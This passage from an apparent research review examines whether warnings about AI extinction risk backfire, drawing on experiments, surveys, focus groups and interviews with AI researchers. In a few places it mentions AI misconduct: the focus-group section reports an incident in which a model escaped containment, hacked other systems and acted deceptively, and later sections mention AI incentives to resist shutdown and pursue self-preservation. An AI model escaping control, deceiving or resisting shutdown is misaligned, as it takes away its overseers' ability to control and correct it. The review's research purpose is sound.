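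The House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. A parliament that issues such a warning is probably less likely to be distracted, but this is little evidence about other parliaments.

The experiments measure people's concerns, so they can't settle whether warnings about extinction draw policymakers' time away from other AI risks. For example, a parliamentary committee with 20 days a year for AI might spend eight of them on advanced models after an open letter about extinction, and delay a bill on deepfakes until the following year. This could happen even if its members and voters were as worried about deepfakes as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as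 human, also notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Researchers could study these by coding committee agendas, newspaper coverage and draft amendments before and after the 2023 letters, but they would still need a comparison, such as countries where the letters got less attention.

### Frightening people

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, conducted around 2023 for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read one of three articles, all explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. One article focused entirely on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

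The frightening article increased perceptions of risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. All three articles significantly increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one increased it most, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most among readers of the frightening article. The frightening and hopeful articles made people slightly more inclined to read and talk about the subject.

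The experiment had a control group and about 300 people in each condition, so it could reliably detect an average backfire of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, and it found none. Readers did find the frightening article less credible, which is the closest thing to a warning sign. Roniger's analysis suggests that fear raised perceptions of risk, while low credibility partly offset this. An article could therefore persuade its readers and still make them trust its author somewhat less. Roniger asked about the article's credibility but not the field's reputation, so it is unknown whether any lasting damage follows.

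Roniger acknowledges that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses. It used only one article for each emotional tone, and Roniger agreed with a commenter that the articles also differed in other ways. To separate the effect of emotion from these other differences, Roniger asked participants how they felt. But only the articles were randomly assigned, and people already inclined to support a pause might also frighten more easily. Roniger also noted that Republicans perceived more risk from AI yet were less supportive of regulating it, so worrying people more won't necessarily lead them to support a law.

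A second study varied how vivid the warnings were. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* presents Tabi Ward's honours thesis, in which 1,794 people from the US, UK and Australia each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and one that used statistics. Concern rose after every story, and rose more after the versions about a victim. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although it was the only hypothetical story.

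The comparison between victims and statistics is sound. The overall rise in concern is less convincing, because it was measured by asking the same people the same questions just before and just after a story. Participants can often guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. An early study of American and Dutch readers, described in *Paper Summary*, had the same problem because everyone in it received the same intervention. These designs could still detect a severe backfire, but participants' wish to please the researcher might hide a mild one.

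### Weak messages and repellent ones

Suppose that 40% of people would sign a petition for AI regulation without seeing any message about it. A message about jobs raises this to 50%, one about extinction raises it to 44%, one about robot rights leaves it at 40%, and one that insults the audience lowers it to 36%. The extinction message is less persuasive than the jobs message, but only the insulting one reduces support. A study that only ranked the four messages could get the order right without showing which ones reduced support.

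*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

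Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method forces respondents to distinguish between messages they might otherwise all rate highly, so this is decent evidence that Americans found these three extinction messages less motivating than the alternatives.

A score of zero means people picked a message as best and worst equally often, and a negative score means only that they picked it as worst more often. Because people had to choose a worst message every time, some messages would have scored below zero even if all 18 had made everyone keener to act. Negative scores are therefore not evidence that the messages repelled anyone. The survey had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it could not have detected a backfire effect of any size.

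Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attempts to build a popular movement around catastrophic risk are likely to be "difficult, or even counterproductive", a view close to Leicht's. The survey supports "difficult", but for "counterproductive" they rely on psychology. They argue, for example, that reminders of death make people defensive, which leads them to dismiss messages about extinction. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI, and the controlled experiments give little sign of it. Extinction headlines made Hoes and Gilardi's participants more concerned, and Roniger's frightening article made people slightly more willing to look into the subject.

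Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, performed so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. The other two mental health messages averaged zero. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace (2024) discusses an informal survey of Americans' reactions to different arguments for AI risk and found its results confusing.

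Asking people what would motivate them is an unreliable method. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages about climate change. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent and directive ones worked better. Similarly, an AI risk message that people don't choose in a survey might still get them to act.

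Extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's British trial. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100 and extinction scored 14. The index compares harms with each other, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction made people less willing to act than reading nothing. The order also depends on whether the question is about willingness to act or perceived threat. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* mentions research by the same group which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

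A campaign that chooses a weak message over a strong one wastes an opportunity, but it doesn't cause counterfactual harm in the sense used here, because without the campaign there would have been no gain. In the example above, the extinction campaign gains four points when the same money could have gained ten. The strong message may also win support for a different goal. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a movement about children and chatbots could stop at measures like parental controls, which would do nothing about the catastrophic risks they also want to reduce.

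### An experiment in which messages discouraged action

The clearest case of AI messages discouraging action is an experiment about the economy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Their preregistered experiment randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. The politician either promised new jobs and faster progress (optimistic), predicted job losses and promised to protect workers (pessimistic), or combined the two messages (balanced).

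In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The researchers also offered participants a choice of three petitions, one matching each statement. Seeing either the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered people's willingness to sign any of them by about three points.

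The balanced statement seems to have made people want government action more but less inclined to ask for it. Perhaps hearing a politician promise to deal with both sides of the problem made a petition seem unnecessary. In a study that measured only opinions, the balanced statement would have looked like a success.

Battiston and colleagues say that "politicizing AI" reduces mobilisation, but that claim is broader than their result, because the drop came from the optimistic and balanced statements. None of the statements mentioned extinction. The result suggests that people who warn about AI could lose some active supporters by using a reassuring or even-handed message, and it gives no reason to think that a frightening one would have that effect. This seems to conflict with Roniger's finding that a hopeful article increased people's intentions to engage, but those intentions were about reading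 and talking, and the two hopeful messages had little in common.

The experiment is also relevant to the fear that warnings drive opponents further away. People who started out positive about these technologies responded more to the pessimistic statement than people who were already negative, while those who started out negative responded more to the optimistic one. If people had resisted statements that contradicted their existing views, the pattern would have been the opposite.

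### Focus groups and a lecture hall

Focus groups are less rigorous evidence, but they can reveal why a message fails. In a dial test, participants continuously adjust a dial or on-screen slider to show how they feel about what they hear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of these tests, held in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

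The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this incident in the second script, and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

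The lesson that a real incident persuades better than an executive's opinion is plausible, but the tests can't establish it because Engagious changed other things too. In the second script, Engagious also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and every group heard a script, so the tests couldn't measure a backfire effect, though participants could have voiced one. The first script doesn't seem to have turned conservatives against regulation, since participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. It is unknown how many would have supported the policies without hearing a script.

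The conservatives in July were reacting to Altman as well as to the message, and they might have distrusted anything he said about AI. Engagious didn't test an extinction warning from a general or a pastor, which could have been received better or worse.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a real outreach event. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

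The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 didn't change. Newcomers' estimates rose most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The ten self-described experts were the only group whose average fell, but this was because two of them lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. A lower estimate isn't necessarily a sign of harm, because Kestin's counterarguments may have been good.

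The lack of a control group matters less here than usual, since little else could have changed people's minds about AI in a single evening. The larger problem is that 93% of the 89 people in the sample already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Only about six people in the sample didn't already agree, which is far too few to detect whether the event backfired among unconvinced people.

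Another 40 attendees completed the first survey but not the second. If none of them lowered their estimates, about 5% of the people who took the first survey did. If all of them did, the figure is 36%, and more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The second possibility is very unlikely, because people skip exit polls for many ordinary reasons, but someone who found the talk ridiculous would have had a good reason to leave early. Kestin and Soares, one of whom gave the talk, acknowledge the self-selection and the possibility that attendees felt social pressure to give higher answers.

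### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of these results were collected in the same sitting in which people saw the message. Persuasion often fades, so a benefit measured after five minutes may be gone in a month. Harm could also take longer to appear than benefit. For example, someone who reads in 2026 that AI may soon kill everyone may come to distrust the writer if their life is much the same in 2029.

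Earlier exposure causes a subtler problem. When Hoes and Gilardi ran their first study in February 2024, the extinction letters of 2023 had already been in the news for months, so many people in the control group had presumably seen similar headlines. The experiments therefore measured the effect of further exposure to the message. If the original warnings had permanently put some people off, those people would have been spread equally across the groups, and the experiment would have shown no difference.

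Participants also read what researchers give them because they are paid to. Outside a study, most people would scroll past the article, and some would see only a clip that someone had posted to mock it. An experiment could imitate this by showing participants a social media feed and letting them choose what to open. The effects on the average person, both good and bad, would probably be smaller.

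None of these studies sampled legislators, their staff, AI researchers or company lobbyists, the groups whose hostility would matter most. The reactions of conservatives in a focus group are poor evidence of how a senator whose donors own data centers would react.

Most of these experiments also don't include a reply from opponents. Engagious tested a techno-optimist script, and participants found many of its claims about health, food and the economy hard to believe, but an industry campaign with a large budget might use better arguments. A more realistic experiment would randomly assign people to see a safety message or not, then randomly assign half of each group to see an industry reply. If the reply reduced support for AI safety more among people who had seen the safety message, for instance by making the warning look hysterical, the safety campaign could do more harm than good even though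 its message worked well alone.

Finally, most of the studies measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it on Change.org. Even a very large study has trouble measuring changes in such a rare action. With roughly 2,700 people reading each statement, the experiment could reliably detect a fall in the signing rate from 3% only if it reached about 1.8% or lower, so a message that drove away a third of the people who would have signed might well have gone unnoticed.

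## Whether a weak first argument makes people resistant

Most of the experiments above measured how people reacted to a single message, so they can't show whether a bad argument makes people harder to persuade later. Psychologists have studied this kind of resistance since the early 1960s. In their experiments, people usually saw a refutation along with the weak argument, whereas AI safety advocates worry that a weak argument does harm by itself.

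### Inoculation in the laboratory

The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory. Many Americans believed that enemy troops had "brainwashed" captured soldiers during the Korean War, but McGuire thought the real problem was that the soldiers had no mental defences against the arguments they would face, according to Prosocial World (2022). Fransen (2023) explains that a weakened counterargument should prompt people to think of reasons for their beliefs, much as a vaccine trains the body with a weakened virus. In the classic version of the theory, people realise that their belief is open to attack (psychologists call this *threat*), see a weak attack and its refutation, and are then better able to resist a strong attack.

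In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested this on 168 students. The beliefs were health advice that almost nobody questioned, such as brushing your teeth after every meal. Each attack was a 600-word message that developed two counterarguments in detail. Before an attack, some students read a refutation of two counterarguments, some read arguments supporting the belief, and some read both. McGuire then measured their agreement with the belief on a 15-point scale.

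| What students read | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Refutation, then an attack using the same counterarguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then an attack using new counterarguments | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation and supporting arguments, then an attack using new counterarguments | 11.25 |

The refutation gave almost complete protection against the counterarguments it covered and none against new ones. If the same were true of AI risk, someone who had heard a refutation of a silly argument about killer robots would still be open to a good argument about something else.

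But everything in this experiment happened within two hours. In two of McGuire's earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between the refutation and the attack, refutations also protected people against new counterarguments. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own reasons for a belief they have never had to defend.

The experiment also showed that a message's immediate effect is a poor guide to the resistance it creates. Supporting arguments strengthened belief the most at first but gave the least protection overall. The extinction headlines that worried Hoes and Gilardi's participants could therefore have made them either more or less open to the next argument, and a survey taken straight afterwards couldn't show which.

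### How long resistance lasts

A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which statistically pooled many studies of inoculation, found that refutations protected people about as well against new counterarguments as against the ones refuted. Resistance was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately, but declined after two weeks. Banas and Rains didn't find that greater threat produced significantly more resistance, which counts somewhat against McGuire's explanation. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites later studies that also found that inoculation wears off over several weeks.

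Most recent work tries to protect people against misinformation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 participants. In one of them, participants estimated how much climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, on a scale from 0 to 100. A misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84 to 80. Among people who read an inoculation message before the petition, the average rose from 85 to 92, so the message must have persuaded them directly as well as protecting them.

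The difference between the inoculated group and the control group was 0.74 standard deviations immediately afterward, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. An online game that teaches people to spot manipulation had a similar effect at first (0.78), but after nine days it had fallen to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. People's memory of an intervention was a better predictor of how long its effect lasted than their motivation to resist misinformation.

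Reminders seem to make resistance last longer. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), resistance lasted at least three months when researchers tested people regularly, but was no longer significant after two months when they didn't.

If bad outreach works like these interventions, a muddled talk in October could make a student harder to persuade in November, but there is little reason to expect that resistance to last a year. A student who keeps being reminded of the talk, for example by friends who joke about it, might be an exception.

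### How the idea changed

The idea reached AI safety largely through the rationalists, an online community that tries to reason more clearly and includes many people who worry about AI. In *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander described inoculation as becoming immune to strong arguments after hearing several weak ones. His definition doesn't mention refutation, but his example includes it. A Christian hears that Jesus was copied from the god Mithras, checks a history book, finds the claim is false, and takes the next atheist less seriously.

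Conor Moreton gave the idea the name "idea inoculation" on the rationalist forum LessWrong, in a since-deleted post titled *Idea inoculation inferential distance*. In the surviving comments, one reader agreed that a quick, poor explanation often leaves people with a distorted version of an idea, and that they then mistake better versions for the distorted one. Another thought that students who hear a simplified version lose interest because they believe they have already understood the idea.

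In *Effective outreach*, rsturrock (2021) linked the worry about idea inoculation to some effective altruists' preference for spreading ideas through groups and universities, which explain them carefully, rather than through media with greater reach. rsturrock noted that if idea inoculation is real, newer or less convincing members should be discouraged from promoting effective altruism to outsiders. That would be a major restriction to adopt on the basis of an analogy.

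These accounts describe different problems. Someone who has practised refuting an argument might resist it whoever makes it. Someone who has decided that AI safety people are fools might still listen to a general or a pastor, so the problem there is reputational damage rather than inoculation. Someone who misunderstood the argument might need only a clearer explanation. Someone who thinks they already know the argument may never hear the good version.

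### What accidental inoculation would require

For a clumsy advocate to inoculate a listener by accident, four things have to happen:

1. The listener notices that the argument is weak.
2. The listener refutes it, or hears someone else do so.
3. The resulting resistance extends to better arguments.
4. The resistance lasts until the listener hears one.

There is decent evidence that resistance can extend to arguments people haven't seen refuted and can last for weeks, but much less evidence that listeners notice and refute weak arguments without help. The experimenters supplied the refutations, so their results don't show how often an audience would come up with its own. If nobody refutes a weak argument, it may persuade people a little rather than make them resistant.

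The belief that advanced AI will be safe also differs from the beliefs McGuire studied. McGuire chose beliefs that students had never needed to defend, and warned that some of the results might not apply to controversial ones. It is controversial whether advanced AI will be safe, since about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Many of them don't already believe it will be safe, so a bad argument for AI risk couldn't protect that belief in the way it supposedly would.

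The laboratory evidence is more relevant to deliberate opponents than to clumsy advocates. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could advertise the silliest claim any campaigner had made, along with a convincing rebuttal, which would closely resemble the experiments. A clumsy advocate would have helped by supplying the claim, but the company could probably have found another one easily, so any single bad article may add little harm.

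McGuire's results suggest another reason to doubt that the harm is large. The refutation worked about as well when students read it after the attack as when they read it before. If the same is true of AI risk, opponents who would have rebutted the strong argument anyway gain little from rebutting a weak one first. However, McGuire tested this only within a single session, and people who have already heard a rebuttal may not bother to listen to the strong argument.

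### A survey of arguments for AI risk

The nearest direct evidence is an informal survey that Katja Grace ran with Nathan Young for the research group AI Impacts, though Grace found the results confusing. They asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and answered the first question again.

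In some rounds, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains the original list. One argument is that humans will build highly capable AI systems with goals incompatible with human welfare, and that these systems will control the future. A counterargument is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

When people saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 80 times, but this result comes from only 40 of the 570 participants. In the main round, 500 people saw arguments without counterarguments. About 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. A gap between increases and decreases at least that large would occur by chance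 about 7% of the time.

Grace and Young compared different rounds of the survey and didn't assign the counterarguments at random, but the counterarguments are the most likely reason for the reversal. A person who reads an argument and a good objection to it may reasonably conclude that the risk is lower than they thought. Inoculation would mean that the same person was then less persuaded by a stronger argument, and the survey didn't test this because nobody in it read a second argument.

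Objections may also affect people differently when nobody answers them. At Soares's Harvard talk, the moderator raised counterarguments, but Soares could reply to them, and the audience's estimates of the risk rose. One commenter on the survey suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which would test whether the objections lowered people's estimates only because nobody answered them.

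The survey does provide some evidence on whether the public notices weak arguments. As a control, Grace and Young included among the arguments for AI risk one that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it did poorly at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some of these answers are probably noise. But if many people can't distinguish an argument that AI could cause extinction from a claim about music production, they are unlikely to work out what is wrong with an argument that experts would find embarrassing. Legislators' technical advisers might be much more likely to do so.

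### The two-stage experiment

rsturrock proposed an experiment that comes close to testing the claim. Students would hear a highly rated speaker on effective altruism, a poorly rated one, or a speaker on an unrelated subject. Two weeks later, researchers would divide each group among the same three kinds of talk and measure how convinced everyone was. No results from such an experiment appear to exist.

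In a simpler version, researchers would randomly assign people to read a weak argument for AI risk, a strong one, or something unrelated, then give everyone the same strong argument a few weeks later. Most importantly, if people who read the weak argument first end up less convinced than people who read something unrelated, the weak argument did harm. The group that reads two strong arguments would show whether any first exposure makes the second less effective.

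Researchers should compare how concerned people are at the end, not how much the second argument moves them. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale of concern. One group reads only a strong argument, which raises them to 60. Another group first reads a weak argument, which raises them to 53, and then the strong one, which raises them to 61. The strong argument moved the second group by eight points instead of ten, which looks like resistance, but reading the weak argument first left them one point more concerned than the first group.

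A few additions would show what caused any harm:

- **A refutation.** Some people who read the weak argument would also read a rebuttal. If only they became resistant, clumsy advocates would matter mainly because of how opponents respond.
- **A different source.** The strong argument would come from the same organisation for some people and an unrelated one for others. Resistance only to the same organisation would suggest reputational damage.
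- **A choice.** Before the second stage, researchers would let people choose between reading about AI risk and reading about another subject, then give everyone the strong argument anyway. A listener might reasonably infer from a weak argument that advocates have no better one, and an experiment that never offered a choice would miss this harm.

Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, the size Maertens and colleagues found after 29 days. A weak argument that inoculates people by accident would probably have a smaller effect than a message psychologists designed to inoculate them. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take nearly 1,600 people per group, plus extra to replace those who don't return. The researchers would also have to report whether more people dropped out after the weak argument.

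Even a large experiment might miss the people who matter most. rsturrock pointed out that a few unusual people may account for much of outreach's impact, and that they may be thorough thinkers who quickly dismiss badly presented ideas. rsturrock left open whether this makes them more or less susceptible to idea inoculation. They could be better than most at finding flaws, and so more likely to refute a weak argument, but also more willing to judge a better one on its merits. Researchers could test this by running the experiment separately on machine learning students or policy staff.

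## What AI researchers and the public say put them off

Machine learning researchers may be among the people most likely to spot a weak argument about AI, and safety advocates need their help because researchers build the systems. Several projects have asked researchers and ordinary Americans what they object to in warnings about AI. Their answers show what they dislike about a message but rarely show that it did harm, because they may have disliked the idea just as much before they heard it. Someone who complains that AI risk is exaggerated may even have been partly persuaded, if they used to think it was nonsense.

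### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Fifty-five interviewees accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the second. Common objections were that developers wouldn't give a system such goals, that testing or human oversight would catch the problem, and that humans have alignment problems too.

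Gates roughly estimates that fewer than 5% of the invited conference authors agreed to take part. The invitation offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, so the sample probably overrepresents friendly people and people who wanted the money, but not people who already liked AI safety. That makes it more informative about ordinary researchers than most data on outreach.

Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees five or six months later, and 82 replied (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). Because only four people didn't reply, survivorship bias could barely affect the results. Forty-two people (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action at work.

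Gates treats these figures as signs that the interviews were useful, but answering yes to the question about beliefs could mean a change in either direction. A researcher who had become more dismissive of AI safety people could also have answered yes. Of those who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the others. A gap that size would occur by chance about one time in six. If it is real, the unconvinced researchers may have become more concerned, found the discussion interesting, or become more opposed to the idea, but the email didn't include a question that would distinguish these.

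Gates also asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, and 24 said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated with the interview, so the result mostly excludes those most likely to have reacted badly. Their frustration is the project's clearest sign of friction, and there is no count of how many people felt it.

Interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), the opposite of what one would expect if outreach using these arguments mainly put off top researchers. The result may be due to chance, because Gates tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests.

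### The readings researchers disliked

In a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 randomly selected conference authors rate eight introductions to AI safety. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Everyone received the materials in the same order.

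| Order | Author and title | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 5 |
| 2 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3 |
| 3 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (first posts) | 1 |
| 4 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 8 |
| 5 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 7 |
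| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 6 |
| 7 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 2 |
| 8 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 4 |

The exact order of the ranking is uncertain. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The written comments are clearer. Researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. Effective altruists tend to like the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, so advocates who choose materials by their own taste may choose badly for researchers.

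An anonymous commenter went further and said that pushing the materials a community finds most natural "can be counterproductive". The study can't show this, because nobody asked the researchers how concerned they were before or after reading. Another commenter on Gates and Burns noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, and guessed that a typical reader would continue their career as before. Whether people enjoy or dislike a text doesn't show whether it worries them. For example, the music production argument in Grace and Young's survey changed nothing, even though people enjoyed it.

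If a bad experience with one argument inoculated researchers against the next, their ratings should have stayed low after Carlsmith's talk. Cotra's essay came next and ranked second to last, but Gates's talk on the same subject came two readings later and ranked second. Whatever annoyed people about Carlsmith's talk apparently didn't make them dismiss everything that followed. This is weak evidence, since no group skipped Carlsmith's talk and everything took place within one survey. The participants also knew that Gates, who was about to pay them, had given the talk they were rating. Gates replied that they had seemed happy to be critical.

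The authors' names may also have affected the ratings, because participants could see who had written each piece. One commenter suspected that words like "speculative" partly reflect the author's status, and suggested swapping the names in a future study. If the ratings changed, that would mean participants were reacting partly to the author, and rewriting the argument wouldn't remove that reaction.

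### A survey with randomly assigned readings

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a better design for detecting harm. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four passages, assigned at random. Three passages warned about technology: Russell's essay again, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focuses mostly on technologies other than AI, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the control, was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention existential risk.

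After reading, participants agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither shift was statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading to the last third of the survey, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing the final answers of two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. Accounting for people's earlier answers would make smaller differences detectable, but the study could still have missed a modest backfire as easily as a modest success.

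Field's participants liked Russell's essay best, though the differences between passages weren't significant either. When asked what was wrong with the passage they had read, one complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to predicting the future of AI by extending a trend line. These complaints resemble the ones Gates and Burns heard, but the complaints alone don't show whether the people who made them became more or less concerned.

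Participants read a randomly assigned text, so Field could check whether more of the 24 people who didn't reach the last third quit after Aschenbrenner's scenario than after the WIRED article. A large gap would be decent evidence that the scenario repelled some readers.

Experts can also become less concerned without being put off. Kestin and Soares suggest that the two experts who lowered their estimates at the Harvard talk could engage better with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data.

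Field argues instead that many experts are sceptical because they have never learned the relevant ideas. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People more familiar with the idea were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

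That correlation is only −0.23, and it could arise because people who find the subject convincing read more about it. The sample also included safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the survey, who would strengthen the correlation whatever its cause. But if Field is even partly right, many researchers are sceptical because outreach never reached them. They could still have been put off by the cartoonish version of the argument that Field thinks public debate often presents.

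### Have researchers' attitudes changed?

Researchers seem to know more about AI safety than they used to. In Gates's interviews, 41% had heard of AI alignment, while in Field's survey, 70% of the academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples aren't equivalent, since Field's invitation may have attracted people interested in safety, but the gap is large.

It is harder to say whether researchers like safety work more or less than before. Only 17% of Field's participants agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about. Many researchers therefore reject some of the movement's claims without resenting its research. This counts against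 the idea that outreach has made safety work disreputable, though researchers who despise the subject may have ignored the email inviting them to take part.

A much larger survey seems less encouraging for people who warn about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common answers.

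O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. It shows that few researchers name extinction as their main worry, but more may still worry about it. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A researcher could hold that view and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the bigger worry. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam's full table, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into several categories.

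The same table may show some irritation with warnings. Hype was the main worry of 5.1% of the researchers, a larger share than named existential risk, and one researcher in the hype group complained that people see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". But that category covers exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated dangers, and the survey had no question about who was responsible for either. O'Donovan and colleagues also suggest that current discourse about AI may be alienating the public, but a survey of researchers can't test that claim of harm.

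Researchers answered these questions in June and July 2024, although the results were published in 2026. AI has advanced so much since the survey that the answers might be quite different today. Measuring a change in attitudes would require putting the same questions to similar people again. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, repeated a 2016 survey as closely as was practical and found that the combined forecast of when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing had moved only from 2061 to 2059. Neither Field nor O'Donovan and colleagues repeated an earlier survey of researchers, so they can't show whether outreach, or anything else, has made the field more hostile.

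### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

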